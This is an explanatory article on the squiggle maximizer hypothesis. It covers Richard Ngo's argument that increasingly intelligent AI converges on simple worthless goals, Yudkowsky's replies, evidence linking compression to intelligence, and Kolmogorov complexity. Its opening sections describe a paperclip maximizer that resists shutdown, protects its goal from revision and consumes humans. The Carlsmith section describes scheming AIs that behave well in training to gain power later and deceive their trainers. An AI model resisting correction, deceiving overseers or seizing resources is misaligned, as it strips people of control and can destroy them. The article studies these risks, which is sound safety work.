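# The squiggle maximizer hypothesis: would more intelligent AI converge on the simplest goals?

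## What the hypothesis says and where it comes from

The squiggle maximizer hypothesis is the conjecture that the goals of AI systems become simpler as the systems become more intelligent, and that the end point is the goal of filling as much of the universe as possible with some small pattern that humans find worthless. An AI with such a goal is called a squiggle maximizer. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out the argument for the hypothesis in July 2024, in an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Ngo, who does not endorse the conclusion, was trying to reconstruct ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI.

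### The paperclip story and its two readings

The idea comes from a thought experiment about paperclips. In the familiar version, someone gives a highly capable AI the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns raw material into paperclips, resists being shut down because that would mean fewer paperclips, and eventually uses the atoms of human beings as well, without any malice towards them. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), an introduction to AI alignment for data professionals, still opens with this version, which it attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and dates to 2003.

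On this reading, the machine does what its makers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Researchers call this outer misalignment.

Yudkowsky says he meant a different scenario, and a historical note in the LessWrong reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives his account. Humans gave the AI a goal other than making paperclips, and its internal processes converged on one that seems completely arbitrary from a human perspective. The AI makes tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips, though any other shape would have served the story equally well. This is a case of inner misalignment, in which a trained system ends up with goals other than those its training signal was meant to instil.

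Yudkowsky later switched to "squiggle", which doesn't suggest that someone ordered the AI to make a product, and the reference entry now uses the new name. Some readers of the entry objected. One said that an AI told to make literal paperclips is not a squiggle maximizer, so the two names refer to different ideas. Another had seen no argument that molecular squiggles are a likelier outcome than paperclips or anything else, and asked where anyone had made one. That is a fair question, and Ngo's essay is an attempt to answer it.

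It is unclear from the early record which reading came first. The first mention is probably a message Yudkowsky sent in March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Bostrom presented his paper that August but must have written it months earlier, so the two may have been working on the idea at the same time. Yudkowsky's message mentions an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", which fits either reading. He remembers an even earlier message about losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with paperclip-shaped molecules, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have publicly reported finding it, so the case that the inner reading came first rests on his own later testimony.

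In a forum comment collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky called the distinction between outer and inner alignment "ahistorical and unYudkowskian" when a reader applied it to one of his 2007 posts. Someone else invented the distinction years after that post. Yudkowsky sometimes uses the terms where they plainly fit, but he does not think they divide the problem cleanly.

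### The terms of the argument

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. A commuter who sets an alarm and runs for the bus has the goal of reaching the office by nine. If she wants to get there only because she needs the wages, that goal is a means to earning them. A terminal goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank gambles by their expected value. Suppose a walker gives 10 to staying dry with empty hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella (whatever the weather) and 0 to getting soaked. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking the umbrella is worth 8, so he takes it. A squiggle maximizer's utility function would be much shorter to write down, because it would depend only on the number of squiggles.

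A representation is the information inside a system that stands for something and lets the system act on it. Ngo counts everything the system needs in order to use a concept. For the concept of a dog, an example raised by a reader of his essay, this includes whatever the system holds about fur, noses and barking, as well as any single brain cell or artificial neuron that becomes active whenever a dog appears.

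An agent's world model is the set of concepts and beliefs it uses to describe and predict the world. A taxi driver's world model includes the street plan of her town, the one-way rules, and the belief that the road past the school is slow at half past three. Compression means storing the same information in fewer bits by using its patterns. For example, a passenger can remember a timetable as "every ten minutes from six until midnight" instead of memorizing more than a hundred departure times.

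Inner misalignment also has an everyday analogy. Two parents praise their daughter whenever she practises the piano, hoping that she will come to love music. She comes to love the quiet of the practice room instead. For years she behaves just as they wanted, and the difference shows only when they move the piano into a noisy living room and she stops playing. The parents praised the right behaviour throughout, so the problem was not their choice of what to praise.

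### Ngo's argument

Ngo presents his case as three claims, of which the first two are premises and the third is the conclusion:

1. As AI systems become more intelligent, their representations become more compressed.
2. The simplest goals are highly decomposable, broadly-scoped utility functions, and goals of that kind roughly resemble squiggle-maximization.
3. Increasingly intelligent AI systems will therefore converge towards some kind of squiggle-maximization.

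A decomposable goal is one where the value of a whole outcome is the sum of the separate values of its parts. A fruit picker's pay works like this if the farmer pays a fixed sum per basket, because no basket affects the worth of another. A broadly-scoped goal applies across large stretches of space, time or circumstance. Ngo contrasts the narrow goal of making as many squiggles as possible in this room with the same goal extended to the planet or to our lightcone, the region of the universe that a signal from here could ever reach.

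The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone, because premise 1 concerns representations in general and premise 2 concerns goals. When a reader of the essay asked how the two combine, Ngo replied that by a simple goal he meant one that is simple to represent. An AI has to represent its goals, so if all its representations become simpler, its goal representations do too. Ngo conceded to another reader that he was assuming a pressure towards simplicity that does not distinguish very much between goals and concepts. That assumption is in effect a further premise, and much of the later dispute is about it. Ngo also says that the link between intelligence and compression in premise 1 may break down as AI systems become arbitrarily intelligent, in which case the conclusion would not follow.

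The claim is also stronger than the one the paperclip story usually illustrates. Writers on AI risk have long used the story to support the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. As Ngo reminded a critic, that thesis is about which agents are possible and leaves open which are likely. It requires only that an AI that wants squiggles could exist, whereas the squiggle maximizer hypothesis requires a tendency that pushes AI systems towards such goals.

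The two stories also disagree about what happens to an AI's goals over time. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the paperclip maximizer never revises its goal, because a revised goal would lead to fewer paperclips. In Ngo's version the goals do change, and he thinks a system might start out aligned and become gradually more misaligned during training. The two accounts are in some tension, because an AI with good reason to protect a paperclip goal from revision would seem to have equally good reason to protect its earlier values from turning into a desire for squiggles.

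Ngo hedged all of this heavily. He described the essay as the version of Yudkowsky's argument for inner misalignment that he wished he had had in his head a few years earlier. He did not claim that the argument was new, that he endorsed it, or that Yudkowsky would. He called arguments about the simplicity of goals "inherently very vague and speculative" and offered his own only to show that premise 2 is plausible. The essay mainly makes the positive case, and he announced two sequels on objections, including the one he found most compelling.

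An early commenter doubted that Yudkowsky would argue this way, and recalled him saying, roughly, that an AI that wanted to tile the universe with sixteen things would wipe out humanity just as surely as an AI that wanted to tile it with one. Ngo replied that he hadn't said an AI would have a single goal. He wrote that the argument works equally well if it has many, and that what needs explaining is why any of them would be to tile the universe with squiggles. This makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less informative about the outcome, since an AI with a hundred goals, only one of them about squiggles, might devote very little of the universe to squiggles.

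### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that it does not matter whether squiggles are small and simple. They could be bigger and more complicated, he wrote, "like building giant mechanical clocks". What matters to him is that they have no value even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, meaning one that can find worth in the aims of minds quite unlike our own. Nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be no more valuable than microscopic ones. He did consider smallness a better than random guess, because an AI that scores one point per object gets the most points from the smallest objects that count, but his further predictions and his case for policy do not depend on it.

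Ngo accepted that the particular type of misaligned goal was not crucial. He had chosen molecular squiggles because they are so clearly worthless, which made them an unusually clean case to argue about, and he said he would change his view if Yudkowsky did not regard them as a central example. He then asked for a rough probability that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles rather than pursue other misaligned goals.

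Yudkowsky answered "Maybe 1:3 against", meaning that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He admitted that he had never pondered the question before that day, and added that the figure did not sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude would put the odds anywhere from about 1:300 to about 33:1, or from a third of one percent to 97%, so it would be a mistake to quote the number as a forecast. It is useful mainly as evidence that Yudkowsky takes squiggles seriously without regarding them as the expected result.

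Ngo also asked how plausible it was that an AI's goals would be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how human civilization is structured. Yudkowsky replied that it would not shock him if they ended up far more complicated than human goals. He described two ways this could happen. In the more obvious one, gradient descent (the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers in small steps) might produce internal preferences much faster than natural selection and biological learning did in humans, and a significant fraction of those preferences might then survive the AI's own reflection on them. He thought the second step much less probable than the first, though not impossible. In the other, some odd, detailed noise appears in the first version of the AI's reflective process and then freezes in place.

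These answers fit badly with the role the essay gives Yudkowsky. Ngo's reconstruction depends on the final goal being simple, while Yudkowsky treats a simple goal as one of several possible outcomes and can describe how the opposite could happen. In a February 2026 post accompanying the slides of a talk, Ngo noted that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression, and pointed to this exchange. The three-step argument is therefore best regarded as Ngo's own, built from Yudkowsky's ideas. Yudkowsky's reputation gives it no particular support, and refuting it would not affect his main reasons for worrying about AI.

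### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion in these discussions comes from running together three separate claims about advanced AI:

- Its goals are likely to be misaligned, that is, to differ from what its makers intended in ways that matter.
- Its misaligned goals are likely to be simple.
- Its misaligned goals are likely to be about tiny patterns.

An AI could have misaligned goals full of intricate detail that no human cares about, in which case only the first claim would be true. If an AI's goal were to make nickel squiggles as large as a solar system, the goal would be misaligned and simple, but not about anything tiny. A goal about tiny things need not be simple either, since a microscopic machine can have a very elaborate design. One reader of the LessWrong entry asked whether all inner-misaligned systems must be squiggle maximizers or only some of them are.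 Yudkowsky's odds imply that only some are, and probably a minority.

If researchers find a model pursuing an aim that its developers did not intend, that by itself supports only the first claim. A demonstration that the goals of AI systems stay complicated would be strong evidence against the squiggle maximizer hypothesis, but it would not make those systems any safer. Yudkowsky's case for alarm needs little more than the first claim and the judgement that the resulting goals would be worthless even by generous standards, while Ngo's conclusion needs all three claims.

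To get from growing intelligence to squiggles, then, each of the following has to hold:

1. More intelligent systems have more compressed representations, and this remains true well beyond the human level.
2. There is a sense of "simple" in which one can compare goals, and it is the same sense in which the representations are becoming simpler.
3. The pressure towards simplicity acts on an AI's goals as well as on its beliefs.
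4. The simplest goals are decomposable, and decomposable into very small parts.
5. The simplest goals are also broadly-scoped.
6. Training does not hold the goals in place, even though developers reward the behaviour that they want.
7. The AI does not itself preserve its earlier, more complicated values against simplification.

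## Does greater intelligence mean more compressed representations?

Ngo bases his first premise on a working definition of intelligence as the ability to discover patterns in the world and take advantage of them. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels has found a pattern, and so has a physicist who finds a law. Either can then store the pattern and a list of exceptions instead of every pixel or measurement.

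The premise does not depend on any particular training method. The compression might come from the main training run, later fine-tuning, step-by-step written reasoning, or techniques nobody has invented yet. Ngo compares this to science, where researchers make breakthroughs in debates, dreams and flashes of insight. One can believe that good science needs compact theories without knowing how scientists find them.

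### Why prediction and compression are the same task

The mathematical support for the premise goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model that assigns a probability to each possible next event. The best code for that model uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event with assigned probability *p*. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, an event with probability 1/8 takes three, and a nearly certain event takes almost none.

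A record of coin tosses can be compressed most when the model's probabilities match the coin. For example, suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives 900 heads and 100 tails in 1,000 tosses. With the right model, each head takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and each tail takes −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.322 bits. The whole record takes 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322, or about 469 bits. A sender who believes the coin is fair uses one bit per toss and needs 1,000 bits. An overconfident sender who expects 99% heads needs about 677 bits, because each tail takes many more bits than it does with the right model.

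Nobody can send 0.152 of a bit, so the code has to work on the whole sequence. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) describes the standard method, arithmetic coding, as narrowing an interval. The sender starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and assigns the lowest 90% to heads and the rest to tails. If the first toss is heads, she keeps the interval from 0 to 0.9 and divides it in the same proportions, so heads followed by tails leaves 0.81 to 0.9. After 1,000 tosses, the width of the remaining interval equals the product of the probabilities of the outcomes. She then sends a binary number that lies inside that interval. A narrower interval takes more digits to specify, and the number of digits exceeds the ideal total by less than two.

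A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the average of −log₂ *p* over the tokens that actually come next, and this average is also the number of bits per token that the text would take up after compression. Training a language model to predict is therefore the same as training it to compress. One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by treating a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a common file-compression program, and had it fill in the missing halves of images, with noisy results. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) calls this construction heuristic and instead offers a formal result that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a class called "monotone".

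### Hutter's thesis and his prize

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who worked with Delétang on the 2023 paper, has long held that compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently, and in 2006 he set up a contest based on that idea. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* argues that compressing data requires finding regularities in them, and that since Wikipedia is a good snapshot of human knowledge, the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to understand all of it. Contestants must shrink enwik9, a one-gigabyte extract of the English Wikipedia, without losing a single character. Anyone who beats the record by some percentage receives that percentage of €500,000, according to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won €7,950 for a record of 110,793,128 bytes, 1.59% better than the previous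 one.

The 1.59% improvement may not have made anything smarter. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk that still listed Orav and Knoll's program as the best entry, Fraser (2026) asked whether such systems learn syntax, semantics or just formatting. He said it must be possible to build a program that fits this one file very closely, and he suspected that the more recent entries do so to some extent. The prize turns Hutter's thesis into a measurable score, but a better score on a single fixed file is weak evidence of general ability.

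### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

Large language models allow a broader test because the same model can compress text and take exams. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the prevailing view is that effective compression can lead to intelligence.

The compression half of the evidence comes from Delétang and colleagues, who used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to compress three datasets of one gigabyte each. It reduced enwik9, a dataset of Wikipedia text, to 8.3% of its size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Chinchilla had trained on Wikipedia, so that figure may overstate its ability. Its results on images and sound were more surprising, because it had trained almost entirely on text. It reduced patches of photographs to less than half their size and recorded speech to roughly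 a fifth, beating PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), formats that engineers designed for images and sound. It picked up the patterns in the pixels and sound samples from the short stretch of data it was given.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 standard tests of general knowledge, coding and mathematics, using a model's average score as a stand-in for its intelligence. For each area they collected roughly 100 million characters of web pages, computer code or mathematics papers, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The fewer bits per character a model needed to compress this text, the higher it tended to score. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect falling straight line, and a line fitted to the results predicted scores with a typical error of about three percentage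 points.

The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the skill, as when Huang and colleagues compared compression of ordinary web pages with mathematics scores. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because those models had apparently seen test questions in training. The correlation cannot establish that compression produces the ability. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to improve at both, so the same pattern would appear if compression only indicated ability without producing it.

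Later work also linked better compression to higher coding scores, but found a logarithmic relationship rather than a linear one. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with several newer models. They suspected the tests, because some models lost marks for badly formatted answers and others had practised on similar questions. So they gave every model the same brief extra training on about 5,000 examples, widened the tests to several programming languages and kinds of task, and measured compression on code published after the models' training data ended. Bits per character then correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. In a relationship like this, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so the same saving adds more points to a strong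 model's score than to a weak one's. The fit was poorer for single tasks and for the database language SQL, and the team chose the logarithm after comparing it with the plain score.

Developers first train a model to predict raw text (pre-training) and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). *Information Capacity* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, and found that it made them worse at compressing plain text, most of all in the latest models with the most sophisticated post-training. This is awkward for the premise, because post-training also makes models better at many other tasks. Huang and colleagues had expected post-training to worsen compression, so they studied only models without it. A defender of the premise can answer that post-trained models have specialized in another kind of text, questions followed by good answers,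 and may well compress that better. This seems plausible, but it means that bits per character on ordinary text is a poor gauge of intelligence for the systems people use as agents.

The models that Huang's and Xuyang's teams compared all date from 2024 or earlier. Ngo's premise is about systems far beyond human ability, and a line fitted to 31 early models is weak evidence about such systems.

### Compressing data and compressing a mind

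A bigger limitation is that these experiments measured how few bits a model needs to encode outside text, while Ngo's premise is about the representations inside the system. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) summarizes the literature as establishing compression as an evaluation criterion, a signal for choosing training data or a mechanism for building compressors. None of these uses involves the size of what a model stores.

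Larger models can compress worse than smaller ones when their own size is counted. Chinchilla 70B compressed enwik9 to 83 megabytes, but its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. When Delétang and colleagues added the parameters to the compressed file, the total was 14,008% of the original size. For a model with 3.2 million parameters, it was 17.7%. For every dataset, they found a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes than they remove from the compressed file. This best size grew with the amount of data.

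A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla compressed enwik9 to 10.2% of its original size. The larger version saves a further 1.9 bytes per hundred bytes of text, but its parameters take up 126 gigabytes more. If the same rates held for other text, the larger version would give the smaller total of parameters and compressed text only after about 6.6 terabytes, more than six thousand times the size of enwik9. So even an agent that compresses its experience perfectly should let its own contents grow as the experience accumulates.

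Another way of counting can give a large network a short description. Sender and receiver can start with the same untrained network and train their copies identically as the data arrive, so the sender never has to transmit the parameters. The total is then the compressed data plus the short program that does the training. Fabrice Bellard's compressors work like this, and *Know Your Limits* (2025), which cites him, gives 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text for methods of this type, compared with 2.58 for gzip. But the receiver still ends up with every parameter, and Ngo's argument is about the contents of the working system.

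*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) addresses the premise more directly because it examines models' internal states. It treats a language model as a lossy compressor, which discards information and keeps only what matters for its task. During pre-training, the representations in OLMo2 7B first expanded, then slowly approached the theoretical optimum for this kind of compression. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little in the later phase, while publicly available models from five families all ended up near the optimum.

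This gives the premise some support, since internal compression increased with scale. However, the study measured how much information about a text the network retains, not how much knowledge the network holds. And if today's models are already close to the optimum, smarter models can't compress much more in this way.

### Three objections to the premise

A reader of Ngo's essay objected that smarter minds represent more things. He wrote that he was more intelligent than a mouse but did not have a more compressed representation of differential calculus, because the mouse has none. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, probably represents calculus more compactly than the reader does, but he also represents a great deal of mathematics that the reader cannot represent at all. If Tao's calculus fits in 20 pages of notes where the reader needs 100, and the rest of Tao's mathematics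 takes 2,000, then Tao's notes are much longer overall even though he compresses calculus better.

The objection refutes the premise if the premise is about the total size of a mind's representations, and the arithmetic on Chinchilla supports the objection. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that any given thing takes up less room in a smarter mind, which may be all Ngo needs, because a goal is one thing among many. But the weaker claim gives less reason to expect simple goals. If storage were tight and the total had to shrink, everything in the mind would be under pressure to shrink, including the goals. When storage grows, the pressure on any single item is slight. A goal that took a million words to write down would fill about six megabytes as plain text, which is less than 0.005% of the space that Chinchilla's parameters occupy, so saving space would be little reason to simplify it.

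Other readers questioned whether more compression is always smarter. One argued that it contributes to intelligence up to some point, but need not beyond that. A weather service that replaced its rainfall records with the sentence "autumn is wet" would save nearly all its storage but give worse forecasts. This objection counts against the premise if "compressed" just means "short", but not if it has the meaning used in the coin example, where every surprise has to be recorded and a model that ignores real structure needs more bits. Ngo uses the second meaning when he describes a pattern plus the details that do not fit it.

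Compressing data into few bits shows that a system has found patterns, but gives little idea of which ones, so it doesn't settle what the system has understood. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper that ties understanding to compression, considers the objection that a program can zip a text without comprehending a word. The paper replies that the program does respond to some structure in the text, if only a shallow one. It also compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress information, but they differ in how much they can predict as a result.

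Ngo himself raised the most damaging objection in the first of his two sequels, which is that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In theory, one could deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model, the theory of elementary particles, but deriving most facts about everyday matter this way is very hard. A child who understands multiplication could work out seven eights by repeated addition, but her teacher still has her memorize the answer. Humans and language models both store enormous numbers of facts they could in principle derive, and Ngo expects that superintelligences would too, because looking something up saves time however good one is at deriving it. The Hutter Prize shows the same trade-off on a small scale, since the record-holding program needs nearly all of the 50 hours allowed by the rules to process one gigabyte.

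Ngo concluded that having compressed representations differs from having *only* compressed representations. A mind that finds a compact theory but still keeps the old facts needs more space than before. He accepted that this makes his original premise "much less plausible".

### From compression to systematicity

To rescue the argument, Ngo replaced compression with a property he calls systematicity. He defines it loosely as the degree to which an agent stores its representations in a hierarchy, where it could rederive those at the bottom from simple ones at the top. His new premise is that increasing intelligence puts pressure on representations to become more systematic.

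His example is a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the animals in her park and then learns evolutionary theory for the first time. She could now forget some of the facts and work them out again when needed, but in practice she wants them at hand, so she stores as many as before, plus the theory. The theory changes how she organises the facts. She can classify one animal's behaviour as kin altruism (helping relatives) and another's as costly signalling (displays that convince because they are hard to fake). She can tell when one of her old concepts was a rough version of a more principled one. When a new species moves into the park, she has a much better idea of what to expect from it.

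The ranger example makes the new premise easy to believe, and the premise avoids both the growing total and the slowness of derivation. But Ngo grants that nobody can currently justify it "in any rigorous way". Instead he offers an analogy with well-run organizations, which settle disagreements by appealing to a higher authority, make major decisions on predictable principles, and pass news to everyone who needs it. He suggests that a mind with simple representations is like a company with few employees, while a mind with systematic ones is like a company with few competing power blocs. He warns against taking the comparison too far.

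The company analogy supports only part of the definition. The benefits Ngo lists are reasons to expect a hierarchy, but they give little reason to expect the top of it to be simple. A company avoids feuds by having a clear chain of command, which works equally well whether the founding charter is one page long or three hundred. The ranger's case does give a reason to expect simplicity, because evolutionary theory is useful to her for being short compared with everything it explains, and the coin arithmetic favors short theories that predict well. But that reason is about prediction, and it applies to goals only if the same pressures act on them, which is a separate dispute.

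Even if an AI can derive its lower-level representations from higher-level ones, the higher-level ones need not prevail when the two conflict. If a park ranger sees an otter do something that evolutionary theory seems to rule out, she should believe her eyes and conclude that she has misapplied the theory. Similarly, an AI might find a simple principle that summarizes most of its earlier values, but keep those values and continue to act on them, treating any conflict as a fault in the principle. The principle would lead to squiggles only if it were among the AI's terminal goals and overrode the older values wherever they conflicted. The original premise avoided this gap in the argument, because it implied that the complicated representations would shrink or disappear.

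No one has measured systematicity the way Huang and colleagues measured compression. A model that derives its answers from a few principles and one that looks them all up would have the same bits per character if they predicted equally well. *Beyond the Black Box* does report one finding that resembles the ranger example. Pan and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models learn the patterns of syntax first and then add facts, starting with the most frequent ones. This fits a mind that stores general patterns and particular facts together, but the order of learning doesn't show whether the model could derive one from the other.

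Ngo's definition also describes whatever is at the top as "simple", but how simple an idea is depends on what the audience already knows. A biologist could explain natural selection to another biologist in a few sentences, but would need many more for someone who had never heard of heredity.

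## What "simple" can mean

Ngo's second premise ranks goals by simplicity, with squiggle-maximization near the top and human values presumably far below. People who argue about the simplicity of goals often don't say how they are measuring it. They might mean the length of the shortest program that states the goal, the number of parameters a network uses to represent it, the computing time needed to act on it, or the length of its description for an agent that already has many concepts. These measures can rank the same goals differently, and on some of them squiggles have no obvious advantage.

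### The shortest program

The best-developed measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where x is the string, |p| is the length of a program p, and U is a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a program of a few dozen characters prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern for a shorter program to use.

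To apply this measure to goals, one can treat a utility function as a program that takes a complete description of a possible history of the world and returns a number. For a squiggle goal, the program would define a squiggle, search the whole history for squiggles, and count them. For human flourishing, it would have to define a human being and a life that goes well, starting from the same bare description of the world, and nobody has come close to writing such a program. Squiggles do well on this measure, but so does almost anything else a physicist could define in a line or two.

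No program can take in an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity, as *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) explains. Writing a 5,000-bit program for a goal shows that the goal's complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. So the common belief that human values are complicated is a judgement based on the descriptions people have found so far.

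### Why the choice of language matters

A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages, the complexities K₁(x) and K₂(x) of every string x satisfy |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c, where the constant c depends only on the two languages. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the theorem independently in the 1960s.

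To prove this, suppose someone writes a Python interpreter in Lisp, and that it takes 100,000 bits. Putting the interpreter in front of any Python program makes it a Lisp program. The shortest Lisp program for a string is therefore at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest Python program for it. A Lisp interpreter written in Python gives a limit in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two limits.

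For long strings, this is almost as good as full agreement. If a string has a complexity of a billion bits, a disagreement of 100,000 bits is only 0.01%. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats the constant as possibly large but irrelevant once strings are long enough. But goals may not be long enough, and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large and can greatly affect the measured complexity of short strings.

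Changing the language can reverse which of two goals is simpler. Suppose that in language A the squiggle goal takes 300 bits and the flourishing goal takes 5,000. In language B, the one-digit program "1" stands for the entire flourishing goal, and any program that begins with "0" runs as an A program once the 0 is removed. B is universal because it can run everything A can, using one extra bit. In B the flourishing goal takes 1 bit and the squiggle goal takes 301, so flourishing is simpler. This is consistent with the theorem. An interpreter for B written in A has to contain the 5,000-bit flourishing program, so the constant is at least about 5,000 bits, which is more than the 4,700-bit gap between the two goals in A.

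*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the same trick, and a universal machine built so that it hardly ever prints rows of zeros. On that machine, a row of zeros counts as more complex than any other string of the same length.

An obvious objection is that language B is contrived. Kolmogorov supposed that "reasonable" languages would give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If he was right, a goal that is many thousands of bits shorter in one reasonable language will be shorter in all of them, so squiggles may be simpler than a full statement of human values in every reasonable language. But the same isn't true of squiggles and other short goals. At eight bits per character, 300 bits is less than 40 characters of plain text, so a disagreement of a few hundred bits is enough to reorder any goals that fit on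 one line. The theorem therefore doesn't rank the simplest goals, which are the ones Ngo's premise is about.

### Brevity for an agent that already has concepts

B also seems less contrived when the "language" is a mind. A network trained on human writing encounters kindness and honesty constantly, so training should favor compact representations of them, but not of a particular arrangement of forty nickel atoms. For such a system, the useful measure of a goal's simplicity may be how much description the goal needs beyond what the world model already provides.

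On this measure, common ideas are simple even if defining them from scratch would take a very long description. A squiggle is simple only if the agent already has a concept of it or can build one from a few concepts it has. An AI that thinks mostly in terms of fundamental physics might find squiggles simple and kindness complex, while one that thinks like a novelist would find the reverse. Ngo accepts that simplicity is relative in this way, since he expects goals to become simple in the AI's own later world model. Predicting squiggles therefore requires guessing what that world model will contain.

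### Carlsmith on parameters

Carlsmith (2023) had to choose among these measures in *Scheming AIs*, which asks a related question: whether AIs will behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. He calls this scheming, and it is a form of deceptive alignment. He put the chance of it at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model trained with baseline methods. One argument for expecting scheming is that an AI can scheme in pursuit of almost any long-term goal, so training could give it a very simple one.

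The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had made that argument using the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and points out that it again depends on the choice of language. People often dismiss this problem by saying that the choice only adds a constant, but he finds it unclear when such constants matter. He suspects that many writers assume simplicity is an objective property that the different measures all track imperfectly. He says this could be right, since different measures often agree, but he does not assume it.

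He mostly uses parameter simplicity instead, meaning roughly how few parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm. This measure doesn't require an imaginary programming language. Unlike a definition in terms of programs, it also gives a reason to expect pressure towards simplicity, because parameters that one part of the network doesn't use are available for something else that may earn reward. He leaves open how to count the parameters devoted to a goal.

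Carlsmith also objects to using "simple" to mean just "probable beforehand". In a town of a thousand people, half of them men, where everyone is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" starts with a probability of 1/2, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. If eight men in the town have brown hair and a dog, "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes about seven bits. Calling the first hypothesis simpler for this reason makes simpler hypotheses more likely by definition, so the label adds no information. Under Occam's razor, hypotheses that score well on some independent measure of simplicity are more likely to be true, which is a real claim because the measure is not defined by probability.

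The squiggle argument can go wrong in the same way. If we call squiggle goals simple because we expect AIs to have them, we can't then use their simplicity to argue that AIs will have them. A broad hypothesis also doesn't make the goals it covers simple. "The AI will want something worthless" may be quite probable because it covers a huge range of goals, but most of those goals could be very intricate.

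### How much would a simple goal save?

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. GPT-4 seems to represent many complex human concepts with roughly a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, go to concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. That comes to about a million parameters per concept, which he considers a conservative estimate. If the simplest possible goal took a single parameter, choosing it over honesty would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

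Even this overstates the saving, because an AI that doesn't value honesty still has to understand it to deal with people who do, especially if it is deceiving its trainers. Once it has learned the concept, all it needs to pursue honesty is some way of directing its behaviour at that concept, which Hubinger describes as a pointer to part of the world model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but it's not clear that somebody who has learned both needs more machinery to pursue one than the other.

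Pointers could still differ in length. In one toy picture, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest ones first, so that pleasure is at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. In binary, the first number takes 4 digits and the second takes 17, a difference of 13 bits. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion), it could give each one a different 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, pointing at a typical concept would take at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the one with the shortest pointer. In a model with a trillion parameters, that is one part in 20 billion. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and doesn't rely on the toy picture, but he concludes that the differences in simplicity may be quite small.

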